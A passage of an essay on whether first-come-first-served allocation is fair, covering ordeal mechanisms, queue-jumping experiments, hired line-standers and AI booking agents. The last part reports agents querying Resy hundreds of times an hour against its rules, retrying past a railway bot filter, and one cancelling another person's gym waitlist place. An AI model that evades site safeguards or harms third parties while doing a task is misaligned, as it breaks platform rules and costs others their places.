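The assumption of equal costs matters in the economic models because it affects what a longer wait shows. Hirsch and Tang give everyone the same cost of time, and note that if costs differ, people can still be ranked by value per hour but the implications for total welfare change. A longer wait shows a greater benefit if costs are equal, but otherwise it could reflect a greater benefit, a lower cost of time or both, and the allocator can't tell which from the order of the line.

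Koh and colleagues also let the cost of time vary between people. The line then does relatively better if the people willing to wait longest have costly time, since they must also value the good highly in money. It does relatively worse if their time costs little. Neither case changes which of the two methods comes out ahead.

### Waiting as a filter for need

Waiting costs a lawyer more than a pensioner, and a government that wants to help poor people may welcome this. In 1971, the economists Nichols, Smolensky and Tideman argued for using waiting time to separate people who should receive a public service from those who shouldn't. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), Nichols and Zeckhauser extended the idea to what they call ordeals, pure costs that people must bear to qualify for a benefit. Tedious paperwork can be one. Eyal and Herlitz, who write on the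 ethics of ordeals, give long waits and travel for healthcare as examples.

Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two people who are both eligible for a transfer. One would gain 100 units of wellbeing from it and the other only 10. If both must lose 11 units to qualify, the first person still applies and gains 89 overall, while the second stays away. The ordeal burdens both equally and works because their benefits are so different. But suppose the person in greater need is ill and would lose 110 units by queueing, while the other would lose only 9. The ordeal then keeps out the person in greater need. Nichols and Zeckhauser therefore require that such restrictions burden "impostors" substantially more than the intended recipients.

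They also argue that a filter can leave the people it burdens better off. In one example, a government taxes a high earner to support a low earner but can observe only income, so the high earner might work less and pose as poor. With no limit on his earnings, the low earner earns 4.375, and the government can transfer at most 1.25 without giving the high earner a reason to pose as poor. Capping the low earner's earnings at 3.6 makes posing less attractive, so the government can raise the transfer to 1.575. The low earner earns less but is better off overall. Similarly, if a tedious form drove away half of the 200 campers at a campground, the other half would have a 20 percent chance instead of 10 percent, which might well be worth the trouble of filling it in.

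### A registration desk in Indonesia

In *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested the filter in an experiment with the Indonesian government across 400 villages. The experiment used PKH, a programme that paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. Eligibility depended on a test of about 30 easily observed assets, such as the size of the house and whether the family had a motorbike. In half the villages, officials followed the usual procedure of listing possible recipients, interviewing them at home and automatically enrolling those who passed. In the other half, families had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the same test. Applying took at most about half a day of missed work, a few kilometres of travel and a few hours of waiting.

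This small burden improved the selection considerably. Recipients in the villages where people had to apply consumed 21 percent less per person than recipients in the other villages, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to get the money. Better lists alone would not have achieved this. Alatas and colleagues used their own survey to work out who would have qualified if officials had interviewed everyone, and those people were less poor on average than the recipients who had applied. After allowing for the time people spent applying, they estimate that applications reduced the poverty gap (how far people fall below the poverty line) by 29 to 41 percent more than automatic enrolment did for the same budget. Even so, only about 60 percent of the very poor applied.

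Making it harder to apply did not improve the selection further. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the study, reports that moving the site an average of 1.7 kilometres farther away cut the number of applicants by about 17 percent, but put off rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. Requiring both spouses to come did not detectably improve the selection either. According to the researchers' model, waits would have to triple to nine hours or more to have a noticeable effect. When the researchers piloted long waits, villagers avoided them by assigning one another times to return.

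Even a short trip deterred better-off families, mainly because they could foresee that they would probably fail the asset test. The poorest families had up to about a 40 percent chance of passing, compared with 5 to 10 percent at most for many families whose consumption was more than twice the target level. A campsite release has no such test. A rich camper who clicks first gets the place, so the ten minutes give her no more reason to stay away than they give anyone else.

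### Closed offices in the United States

In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Deshpande and Li found the opposite pattern in American disability programmes. The Social Security Administration's field offices help people file claims but don't decide whether they are disabled. When an office closes, applying becomes harder while the medical standard stays the same. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later, before and after the closings.

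Applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 percent, so the share of applicants who succeeded fell by about 7 percent (0.84 / 0.90 ≈ 0.93). If the extra trouble had mainly kept out people with weak claims, that share would have risen. The largest declines were among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

The closings added about ten minutes to the drive to an office and 37 minutes to the journey by public transport. But Deshpande and Li attribute only 4 percent of the fall in applications to driving distance, 54 percent to congestion at the neighbouring offices, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. At the neighbouring offices, walk-in waits grew by about five minutes and claims took about three days longer to process. People on the margin of applying behaved as if their time were worth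 $100 an hour. Few people with low earnings could earn that much, so the figure probably reflects difficulties besides lost time, such as completing a long form without help.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two programmes imposed different kinds of burden. In Indonesia, applicants had to make a trip and wait, and an official then asked them the questions. The American applicants had to assemble medical records and detailed paperwork. Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own model gives the opposite result if applying takes mental effort that is harder for people with low earning ability. Both programmes also tested applicants later, so a later test is not enough to make an ordeal sort applicants well.

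Whether an ordeal is worthwhile also depends on who the programme is for. Deshpande and Li estimate that, by the government's standard of disability, the closings cost society 5.4 times what they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only the most severely disabled count as deserving, the closings produce a net gain. An allocator who says that effort shows need would have to specify which need and check who drops out. A camper who gives up on the 7:00 release may not care much about camping, or may have found the website too hard to use.

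### The gain and the loss from removing the cost

Waiting limits and sorts claimants by using up their time, and that time is wasted. An allocator who wants people to show their keenness by waiting has to accept this waste, while one who spares them the wait needs another way to choose, such as a lottery or a money price.

Suppose a program did the ten minutes of work for each of the 200 campers for free, and nobody else joined. Every camper would still have a 10 percent chance, and together they would be $667 better off. The change could also admit people whom the effort of applying had unfairly kept out, like the very poor families in Indonesia who never applied or the Americans who gave up after their office closed. It would be odd to insist that people keep doing work that benefits nobody directly.

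However, the cost also limits the number of claimants. If trying takes ten minutes of work, it stops being worthwhile at 360 campers. If it cost only ten cents and enough other people valued a place at $60, it would be worthwhile until there were 12,000. Each would have one chance in 600, and together they would again spend the whole $1,200. The cost per person would be 97 percent lower, but the total waste would be the same.

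If trying took no time or effort, there would be no waste of this kind, but no sorting either. The joining condition would exclude only people to whom a place was worth less than its fee. Someone who would gain a dollar from camping would have the same chance as someone who would gain $200. Losing the sorting would matter little if campers' values ranged evenly from $0 to $120, because in that case a line at the counter wastes more than its sorting gains. The loss could be serious if a few campers have a far stronger reason to go than everyone else.

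### Equal costs and limited costs

Limiting what anyone can spend to be early doesn't make the cost equal for everyone. Whether the cost is equal affects what we can infer about people from their places in the order, while the limit affects how much of the good one person can compete for.

Waiting in line can limit how much one person claims even when it costs some people much less than others, as the pensioner in the table shows. If his time costs him nothing, then by the joining condition he would wait any length of time for any benefit. His free mornings give him a large advantage over the shop assistant in any one line. But he still has to sleep, and if three campgrounds open their counters at 7:00, he can stand at only one of them.

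An equal price for everyone can also fail to limit how much one person takes. Suppose all 200 campers have the same program, which costs each of them one cent per attempt. If one camper enters under 100 names while the others enter once, and each entry is equally likely to win, he can expect to get about seven of the 20 places. Each of the others has about a 7 percent chance of getting one. He can keep entering because the attempts don't tire him or take up his morning. The campground can partly replace the missing limit with a rule of one place per person, provided it can check who people are, but he could still try for every campground and every weekend of the summer.

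Odahara's *Reversing Reserve Logic* (2026) builds a similar difference into a model of access to scarce goods such as concert tickets. Participants compete by putting up a commitment, such as a deposit, instead of by waiting. The intended users all value the good equally, but the most each can commit varies. An automated entrant values the good less, but can match any commitment the rules allow and open as many accounts as it needs. Even without the entrant, a larger deposit shows how much a user can afford, not how much the user wants the ticket. The entrant creates a further problem because the users' limits don't apply to it.

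## Were the costs ever equal? Free time, disability and hired stand-ins

The lawyer, the shop assistant and the pensioner each sacrifice a different amount by waiting an hour in the campground line. Whether that makes the line unfair depends partly on whether people expect everyone in a queue to make about the same effort, or only expect whoever came first to go first. Psychologists and economists have studied these expectations by pushing into queues, offering money for places in them and asking people to compare queues with other methods of allocation.

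### What people in queues object to

In a study published in 1986, the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues pushed into 129 lines at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* reports that people physically removed the intruder in 10 percent of cases and reacted in some way in about half. In 22 trials with a single intruder and no other accomplices, the person directly behind the intruder objected 8 times. *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* (Jarrett, 2008) notes that people were far more likely to react when someone stepped in right in front of them than when it happened several places ahead, although the delay was the same.

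Pairs of intruders drew more and harsher objections. But 18 of the 23 trials with pairs took place in the ticket line at Grand Central Terminal, where people had trains to catch, so the setting may explain part of the difference. According to Psychology in Action's *Milgram's Other Work*, people behind the intruder protested more than people in front, who lost nothing. Fewer people protested when Milgram placed accomplices in the line who did not object. So people were partly defending their own time and partly following others' example.

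A field experiment that Schmitt and colleagues published in 1992 better separates people's reactions to the delay from their reactions to the breach of the rules. At the Grand Central ticket counter, an accomplice stepped in ahead of a customer 120 times. In half of the trials the accomplice was an obvious intruder, and in the other half he or she pretended to be joining a friend already in line. Customers reacted to the intruder in 37 percent of trials if they were last in line, and in 60 percent if two people stood behind them. They reacted to the supposed friend in only 10 and 13 percent, respectively. The customer had one more person to wait for in both cases, so most of the difference came from the friend's apparent right to be there.

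In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) asked fans of the rock group U2 about imaginary cases of line-cutting while they waited overnight for places on the concert floor. Jarrett reports that an intruder behind them upset the fans as much as one in front. An intruder behind a fan doesn't affect that fan's place, so the fans were not only defending their own places. Milgram found less protest from people who had nothing to lose, but he counted what people did, and someone can disapprove of an intruder without speaking up.

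None of this shows that people want everyone to wait equally long, which Zhou and Soman (2008) tested separately in *Consumers' waiting in queues*. Someone who arrives just after a large group may wait much longer than average even when everyone is served in order. In three studies, they found that customers resent such differences when they can blame the business for them, but only if the business has served people in the right order. If it hasn't, the order bothers them instead.

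Even this ranking may be partly a matter of custom, like queueing at bus stops. In three experiments, Chatterjee (2020, *Order of justice in queues of emerging markets*) found that a business could sometimes please customers more by relaxing the order of arrival so that each person's wait matched the service they needed, roughly as an express checkout does.

The economist Felix Oberholzer-Gee tried to buy places in line, an experiment he reports in *A Market for Time* (2003). As he explained on Freakonomics Radio, ten researchers approached hundreds of people in a university cafeteria, a railway station, a food court and a motor vehicle office in Philadelphia. Each researcher asked someone near the front to let them cut in, offering anything from nothing to $10. If asked why, they said only that they wanted to pay faster. About 45 percent of people agreed when offered no money and about 75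 percent when offered $5 or $10, though few of those who agreed took the money.

People seem to have treated a high offer as a sign that the stranger was in a hurry, and then helped for free. Oberholzer-Gee concludes that they felt obliged not to profit from a shortage. When the researchers repeated the request the next day, people were much less friendly and told the researchers not to expect this every day. Anyone who said yes also made everyone further back wait longer without asking them.

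A survey question compares queues with the alternatives. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, asked 191 adults in Vancouver how a football team should sell a limited number of tickets on the day of a popular game:

| Method | Most fair | Least fair |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 68% | 7% |
| Lottery | 28% | 18% |
| Auction | 4% | 75% |

Kahneman and colleagues observe that economists would rank the three methods in the opposite order for efficiency. More than twice as many people called the queue fairest as called the lottery fairest, even though a lottery gives everyone the same chance more reliably and takes no effort. This also counts against the view that people like queues for their equal chances.

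They may have thought that a fan who comes early has earned a ticket, or has shown how much the game matters to them. UCLA Anderson Review describes six studies in which people judged schemes that allocated scarce goods by time, effort, money, connections or status. Participants thought goods should go to those who want or need them most, and they judged a scheme fairer the more clearly it identified those people. They believed a long wait was a good sign of that want or need.

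This is the best evidence that people care about effort, but it suggests that they value waiting as a sign of how much someone wants something, which is different from wanting everyone to make an equal effort. The sign is reliable only if waiting an hour is about equally hard for everyone. None of these experiments told participants that some people in the line could wait much more easily than others, so we don't know whether they would still have preferred the queue. The experiments do support the claims that people will defend the correct order, sometimes even when they have nothing to gain, and that they dislike seeing places bought.

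### Who is able to come early

Philosophers who criticise first-come-first-served mostly object to how it works in practice. John and Millum quote Norman Daniels, who says that in medicine it "favours patients who are better off and better educated". Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel argue that it lets wealth, power and connections determine who gets treatment. They and Daniels prefer lotteries, which they consider harder to corrupt.

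Each part of the participation cost can produce this kind of advantage. Educated and well-connected people are more likely to hear of a release, and people who control their own working hours can keep the time free. A mobility impairment can make a person slower to reach a physical queue and make standing in it harder. John and Millum report the criticism that some Americans who need a transplant get onto the waiting list earlier because they have better access to medical care. Two patients who fell ill on the same day can therefore have different recorded waiting times.

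Some campgrounds book part of their campsites online and leave the rest for whoever turns up, which makes it possible to measure the advantage. Will Rice, a researcher at the University of Montana, studied five such campgrounds in national parks, using mobile phone location data to estimate where campers lived. The university's *Camping Reservations* (2022) reports that campers on the reserved sites came, on average, from areas with significantly higher incomes and more white residents than campers on the walk-up sites.

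Both kinds of campsite were allocated first-come-first-served, one by time of booking and the other by time of arrival, so the difference lies in what campers had to do to get a site. To book online, a camper has to plan months ahead and be at a screen when the sale opens. To get a walk-up site, a camper has to drive to the park without knowing whether there will be room. That also takes free time, but apparently it doesn't favour wealthier areas as much.

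The study has limits as a test of fairness. It describes the areas that campers came from, not the campers themselves, and a wealthy area also has poorer residents. It also compares two groups of people who got a campsite. Some of the difference between the groups could arise because people with higher incomes prefer to plan ahead, in which case they would be overrepresented among everyone who tried to book, not just those who succeeded.

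*Online Reservation Systems, Buying Frenzies, and Equitable Access*, a policy brief, comes closer to isolating the effect of the race itself by using lotteries as a benchmark. It finds that the winners of online races live in wealthier zip codes, and says such races can reward speed, information, flexibility and access to technology. At seven national parks, people with reservations in the most competitive markets came from zip codes where the median household income was 3 to 5 percent higher, or $2,400 to $4,000 more if the comparison area's median is $80,000. Opening bookings six months ahead was associated with a rise of about 5 percent in users' income.

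Those differences are modest and don't suggest that online releases have become a privilege of the rich. But an average for a whole zip code can hide large differences between neighbors. A nurse on the early shift and a consultant who works from home may live on the same street, and only the consultant is free at 7:00. On Science Friday, Rice said that up to 19,000 people may try for 57 campsites at a popular campground as soon as booking opens, which gives each of them a 0.3 percent chance. He added that this figure covers only people who had the free time to be at their computers.

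### Hired line-standers and assistants

People who have more money than time can pay someone else to wait. To see what this does to a queue, take the three campers who want the last place at the counter, which opens at 7:00. Suppose they can all hire a line-stander for $15 an hour, which then replaces the cost of their own time:

| Camper | Benefit above the fee | Longest wait in person | Longest wait with a line-stander |
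|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $120 | 1.5 hours | 8 hours |
| Shop assistant | $60 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Pensioner | $30 | 6 hours | 2 hours |

The pensioner wins the place unless the lawyer can hire a line-stander. Sending one just before 1:00 costs the lawyer about $90 for six hours, which the pensioner can't afford to match. The shop assistant loses in both cases. Hiring line-standers therefore gives the place to the person who would have won an auction, even though everyone has followed the order of arrival.

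The political philosopher Michael Sandel criticises this trade in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). His examples include lobbyists who pay others to queue for seats at congressional hearings, and people who sell their places in the line for free Shakespeare performances in New York's Central Park. He objects that people without money lose their chance, and that selling access can corrupt the good itself. A free public performance is meant as a gift to the city, and trading the tickets turns it into something else. Sandel raises the same worry about scalped campsites in Yosemite. The objection about corruption would still hold if everyone were equally rich, so adjusting the costs could not answer it.

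Economists defend line-standing as a trade that benefits both sides. If the line-stander's time is worth $5 an hour, six hours in line cost her $30, and she comes out $60 ahead. The lawyer gains $30, so together they are $90 better off, while the pensioner would have gained only $15 from winning the place himself. In money terms, hiring the line-stander produces a much larger benefit, though the pensioner may still have wanted the trip more.

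The defence also has to account for the extra demand that line-standing creates. The lawyer would have stayed at home if he'd had to wait in person for more than an hour and a half. *The Economics of Line-Sitting*, which models the practice for businesses that serve people in turn, finds that it attracts customers who would not otherwise join. This can benefit both the business and its customers, but the longer lines can also leave customers as a whole worse off. In a physical queue, a line-stander takes up only one place, as the customer would have done, but the people behind still lose out if the customer would not have come in person.

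When the allocator sells access to a faster line, it keeps the money. Frazelle and Katok, in *Paid Priority in Service Systems Theory and Experiments*, describe theme parks that charge for a shorter queue. Such schemes can give faster service to people for whom waiting is a greater burden, but critics have accused them of promoting a "money-talks culture" and dividing society. *The Economics of Line-Sitting* finds that selling priority tends to make customers worse off because the business keeps more of what they gain. In the paper's model, this gives private line-standing an advantage over official fast lanes. However, official fast lanes have a public price, and visitors in the ordinary line know that others can pay to go ahead.

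Perry and Zarsky distinguish paying to skip a queue from other exceptions to the order of arrival. They call methods that depend on money "circumvention strategies", and exceptions based on consent, special need, merit or special skill "wealth-blind exceptions". For example, the fund that compensated victims of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill processed claims in a single queue and let only claimants in financial need skip ahead. The distinction helps to explain Oberholzer-Gee's results. Someone who lets a hurried stranger go first consents because the stranger seems to need it, but accepting $10 would make it a sale.

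John and Millum give a reason to object to such sales. Where people have unequal amounts of money, they consider first-come-first-served fairer than allocation by willingness to pay, which favours those who have more. A campground may keep its fee low and use a queue for this reason. Hired line-standers bring back allocation by willingness to pay, and the campground doesn't receive the money.

A personal assistant does the same thing less visibly. An executive can ask an assistant to book at 7:00, and because the assistant is already on salary, the attempt costs the executive nothing extra. People in a physical line can see who is standing there, but an assistant's online request looks like everyone else's.

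Line-standers and assistants are the closest precedent for AI agents, because the person who gets the place doesn't have to be there. Allocators have often tolerated them, possibly because there were never very many. A line-stander has to be paid for every hour and can stand in only one line, and few people employ an assistant. The experiments at Grand Central and in Philadelphia don't directly show what people think of paid stand-ins, because nobody in them was openly paid to hold a place. They do suggest that people accept a newcomer who joins a friend in line much more readily than an intruder, and that they become less generous when the requests become a habit.

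### Can the faults be corrected?

John and Millum reply that such faults are neither universal nor inevitable. If everyone had good healthcare and equal opportunities for check-ups, and knew when to have one, a transplant list that took account of waiting time would not discriminate in this way. Where those conditions don't hold, the allocator can compensate by giving more help to patients who know less about the health system. It can also let people with mobility impairments go to the front of a physical queue, or replace the queue with a virtual one.

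John and Millum add that lotteries have the same problem. Very wealthy Americans can register for a transplant in several places. They compare each place to a separate lottery for matching organs, and a patient on more lists has a better chance. Rules can reduce such abuse. In 1999, the organisation that runs the American transplant system changed how hospitals list heart patients, partly to stop hospitals from gaming the system, and the change appears to have worked. A little unfairness may also sometimes be worth accepting. A bakery that held a lottery every 20 minutes would be slower than one that served customers by numbered ticket, and its customers' waits would be less equal.

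This is a good answer to anyone who thinks queues are inherently unfair. It helps less with the 7:00 release, because the allocator can only correct a disadvantage it can see. A guard can notice that someone is on crutches, but a booking site has no record of the bus driver who would have logged in if her shift had started later. Corrections can also shift the burden to someone else. A virtual queue helps people with bad backs because they don't have to stand, but it favours those with fast connections and quick hands. An AI agent might help a disabled camper book faster. Rice's figures suggest that putting campsite bookings online can favour wealthier areas even though nobody has to stand in line.

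The comparison with lotteries is also uneven. The transplant patient's advantage comes from entering several draws, and an allocator that controls the whole supply can prevent this by allowing one entry per person, if it can check identities. Being quick or free at 7:00 then gives nobody an advantage in the draw, whereas a race rewards both even if everyone enters only once. An allocator that could correct its queue's faults but doesn't also can't rely on John and Millum's reply, because the queue may not yet be "sufficiently just" for the duty of fair play to apply.

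### Three meanings of "roughly equal"

The claim that taking part costs everyone about the same can mean that everyone spends about the same amount of time on it. This version is the easiest to check, and it resembles the equal waiting times in Zhou and Soman's studies. It is true of the 200 campers who each spend ten minutes preparing for the release, even if some gave up paid work and others gave up free time. But people have to spend the time themselves, so the claim is false of the lawyer who sends a line-stander to wait six hours for him.

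The assumption can also mean that everyone bears about the same burden. The arguments that early arrivals deserve the good, or that they want it most, depend on this version, which is the least likely to be true. An hour can cost one person 16 times as much as another, as with the lawyer and the pensioner, and that figure doesn't include pain or exhaustion. The assumption is more plausible within a narrow group, such as healthy students who queue for tickets on the same campus during a holiday.

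The remaining version allows hours and burdens to differ, as long as luck still plays a large enough part in deciding who wins. This version fits equal chances, and it can hold even when the differences are considerable. But whether it holds also depends on the size of the crowd. "When the odds are that low, any little advantage makes a huge difference," Rice told Wyoming Public Media (2022), giving a slightly faster connection or one more friend as examples.

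A simple model supports his claim. Suppose requests reach the booking site at random moments during the two seconds after 7:00, and one camper's connection is a tenth of a second faster than everyone else's. With 200 campers and 20 places, requests succeed if they arrive in about the first 0.2 seconds, so an ordinary camper has a 10 percent chance and the faster camper has 15 percent. With 19,000 campers and 57 campsites, the cutoff falls to about 0.006 seconds. An ordinary camper then has a 0.3 percent chance, while the faster camper has about 5 percent, nearly 18 times as high.

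Over ten releases of the smaller kind, an ordinary camper has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one place, and the faster camper has an 80 percent chance. Most people would probably call that roughly equal. Over ten releases of the larger kind, the chances are 3 percent and 42 percent. The faster camper is a tenth of a second ahead in both cases, but in the larger crowd that lead affects the result far more than luck does.

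## How AI agents remove the cost of taking part

Even a camper whose connection is a tenth of a second faster has to find out about the release, keep the hour free and sit at a screen. An AI agent can do most of this work. Asking one to handle the 7:00 release takes the camper about a minute instead of ten. At $20 an hour, that cuts the cost of the camper's time from $3.33 to 33 cents, and the same message can cover every release of the summer.

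### From a text message to a booking

Finding out when a release happens used to take some research. The Hustle's *The rise and fall of #FreeRezy* describes three finance workers who looked up when the best restaurants in New York released their tables, set alarms and booked from several accounts on Resy, a reservation platform. An agent can do the same research for one user. It can also keep track of release dates, which is tedious when each arrival date has its own. Ontario Parks opens bookings at 7 a.m. five months before each arrival date, according to CFRA's *The silent war to book a campsite* (2026). A family that would take any of eight summer Fridays therefore has to be at a screen on eight mornings.

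The work of finding out what was available also kept some people out. Isaacs (2026), in *The AI in the line*, interviews Keiwan Wind, who teaches information systems at McMaster University in Canada. Wind expects agents to search continuously for affordable campgrounds and classes on behalf of people anywhere in the world. Wealthier outsiders who would never have heard of a town's swimming lessons could then compete with residents for places.

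An agent also makes it much easier for people to take part in a release when they are busy. The bus driver on the early shift can now try for a campsite at 7:00, which makes the release fairer to her. One agent that people use this way is Instinct, an invite-only assistant that has no app of its own and that users text or call (NDTV Profit, *What Is Instinct?*, 2026). According to *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, a guide by the bot-detection company Fingerprint, it runs on a cloud computer with a real browser and the user's stored passwords, so it can work on a task for hours.

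The user may still have to be reachable. If a website requires a security code, Instinct texts the user for it. Meta says its assistant, Muse, asks for approval before it buys anything, according to Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد المطاعم إلى الوراء!*. The bus driver could give her approval during a break, but she may lose the campsite if the request comes while she is driving.

An agent saves the most work by watching for openings. In September 2026, an Israeli venture capital investor asked Instinct, an AI agent, to get him a table at a sought-after Manhattan steakhouse. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, the agent queried Resy about 200 times an hour, and checked every 0.4 seconds around the times when new tables were released. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, dates the case to August and quotes CNN's report that the agent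 searched "hundreds of times every hour of the day".

At that rate, an agent makes 4,800 checks a day. A person taking five seconds per check would need more than six and a half hours a day to match it, spread evenly over day and night. Around a release, someone refreshing by hand every two seconds would see a new table before the agent one time in ten, by the formula for a refresh race.

The investor didn't get his table. Resy blocked his account, and he found out only when he tried to book a meal with his parents. The company later restored the account but said it doesn't allow outside bots. The investor had put almost no effort into the search, so he had little reason to notice how the agent was conducting it. Other users have had stranger surprises. Willison (2026) recorded an agent that cancelled another person's place on a gym's waiting list.

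### Twenty-one minutes for a train ticket

Agents are least reliable at completing the booking. In *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct*, Kawale (2026) describes trying to get a short-notice Indian Railways ticket, which goes on sale at 10 a.m. the day before travel. Kawale had a reporting assignment that morning and gave the job to Instinct, hoping it would get from login to the payment page in two minutes.

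By the time sales opened, the railway's website had rejected the agent seven times in a row because its bot filter couldn't distinguish the agent from a malicious program. The agent kept opening a fresh browser every 30 seconds, and after 30 rejections it loaded the page at 10:11. It looked through 34 trains, found no seats on Kawale's first choice and took 18 seconds to switch to another train, which had 12 tickets left. It then sent a payment code to Kawale, who entered a PIN, and the ticket arrived 21 minutes after sales opened.

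A quick human with a saved payment card could have done better. Kawale got a seat only because the second train hadn't sold out, and an agent that slow would have no chance at a campground where every site is booked within five seconds. But the agent spared Kawale the wait. It kept trying through 30 rejections while Kawale was at work, and a person trying by hand might well have given up after ten.

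Restaurants may be easier for agents because diners usually pay at the table. Ben Leventhal, whose company runs a dining rewards programme, made this point about payment fraud at a June panel reported by Kahn (2026) in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*. Another speaker said that customers couldn't easily get an agent to complete a purchase. This is already out of date for some websites, because Muse and Instinct spread widely only in the following months, but it still holds for others. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), quoting The Verge, lists Amazon and Delta Air Lines among the companies that have blocked agents.

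### What older bots could already do

Programs were taking cancelled restaurant tables long before anyone had an AI agent. Fortune (2014) described TableSweep, a website that scanned fully booked restaurants on the platform OpenTable every five seconds and took the first table that came up. It checked 720 times an hour, more than three times the usual rate of the investor's agent. Anyone could use it for free, without knowing how to program. So neither the speed of AI agents nor the ability to use them without programming is new.

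TableSweep, however, worked on only one platform, and someone had to build it first. An agent can use websites that its makers never planned for. People have used Instinct to look for a table at a Manhattan restaurant and an Indian train ticket, and Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) describes a software engineer who tried it while selling on eBay. More than 20 listings appeared on his account so quickly that eBay concluded it had been hacked and locked him out.

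Users can now also get a bot by asking for one. The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, tested whether an AI bot could wait in line for a sought-after booking. Isaacs reports that it was remarkably easy to get the booking as soon as it became available. Wind thinks the test matters because it shows how much easier it has become for people who can't program to use a bot. A single test can't show how often these bots succeed, and Kawale's morning suggests that their success rate varies a great deal between websites.

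The older bots mostly served people who wanted to resell their bookings, partly because a reseller could recover the cost of a bot much sooner than a diner could. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reservation scalpers are headed for Philly. Can restaurants clap back?* (2026) cites a figure from the resale website Appointment Trader that sellers average $172 per reservation. If a script takes $1,000 worth of work to write and maintain, a scalper recovers that after six sales. A diner who values a table at $60 more than the price of the meal would have to book 17 tables, so the script isn't worth writing for her. If she only has to send a message to an AI agent, the effort is worthwhile even for one table.

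For the same reason, people didn't use bots to get goods that nobody could resell at a profit. Few scalpers would write a program to book a town's swimming lessons, but a parent with an AI agent can use it to book them as easily as a restaurant table.

Scalpers also leave traces because they book in bulk. A manager at a New York bar told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that bot accounts often had jumbled email addresses, or a history of prime-time bookings every Friday and Saturday for weeks. In Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*, a Resy representative pointed out that no human can make 100 reservations in two seconds. The investor, by contrast, used his own account and wanted one dinner. Only the number and timing of the requests distinguished him from a very keen diner, and an agent that spaced out its requests would have been harder to spot.

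### The telephone in London

Some restaurant owners would rather not take online bookings. *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026) summarises a Guardian report from 28 November, four days after Meta launched Muse in Britain. The Guardian spoke to Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, who answers the phone himself from 11 each morning. He had recently taken a call from a realistic voice that sounded slightly off, and asked whether it was a bot. It answered, "Yes this is an AI booking process" (Faisal, 2026, *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*), and Strauss told it never to call again.

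Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026) reports that Strauss would drop online booking if he could. Jeremy King, who owns three London restaurants, told the Guardian that he was making them "more analogue" and that guests might find it easier to get a good table by phone.

This is thin evidence of a general return to the telephone, since it rests on two owners, one of whom was already answering the phone. A telephone doesn't keep agents out, either. The bot that phoned Strauss, which the reports don't identify as Muse, might have got its table if he hadn't asked what it was. Instinct can phone businesses too, according to Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. A phone line does slow agents down, because one person can answer only one call at a time, whereas a website can receive thousands of requests a minute.

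### How common is it?

Nobody has counted the agents at a typical release. Wind says that there is no good evidence of how widely people use them for campsites, swimming lessons or summer camps, and Business Quarter found no comprehensive figures for British restaurants. The available numbers measure something else, and several come from companies that benefit from the growth, such as OpenTable (2026):

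| Figure | Who supplied it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million installations of Muse in 12 days | Apptopia, a research company, via Globes | Installations, whatever people used it for |
| More than 100,000 users of Instinct in September 2026 | A press report, via Fingerprint | Users for all tasks |
| Nearly $1 billion a year in transactions through Instinct | Its founder, via Globes | Purchases of all kinds, about half of them travel |
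| 44% of Americans plan to use AI more for finding and booking tables | OpenTable's survey, via Ynet | Intentions for 2026 |
| 17 times as many diners seated through AI integrations as a year earlier | OpenTable | Approved channels, with no starting number |
| About 46% of traffic blocked as suspected machines | Kawale, on the Indian railway website | Requests, not people |

Traffic figures can greatly exaggerate how many people use agents. Suppose 240 diners each look at a restaurant's page 20 times in a day, and one more diner has an agent that checks it 4,800 times. Half of the traffic then comes from an agent, although only one diner in 241 uses one.

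Surveys can mislead in a similar way, because choosing a restaurant is different from racing for a table. Menufy (2026), a company that sells online ordering to restaurants, found that 60 percent of consumers use AI tools to help decide where to eat, but only 2 percent would order from an unfamiliar restaurant on an AI recommendation without checking another source. OpenTable says it has seated 3 million diners through "voice AI", but those systems answer the phone for restaurants. That total is also tiny beside the 2 billion seats it says it helps fill each year.

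A fast sell-out also doesn't prove that bots were at work. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes trying to book a San Francisco restaurant at noon on the day it released its tables. A month of reservations went in about 90 seconds, and Barmann found it hard to believe that humans had taken them all. Bots may have been involved, but Recreation.gov's managers denied a similar suspicion about campsites, and thousands of people waiting for a few hundred tables can take them all in 90 seconds by hand.

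Restaurant owners have somewhat better information because they see who turns up. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, said that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and to contain errors, such as a table for five when the party is two. This is one owner's impression, and she may mainly notice the bookings that go wrong. But it is what one would expect if booking takes no effort. Someone who has refreshed a page all week for a table probably wants to eat there more than someone whose agent found one overnight, who may not even remember asking for it.

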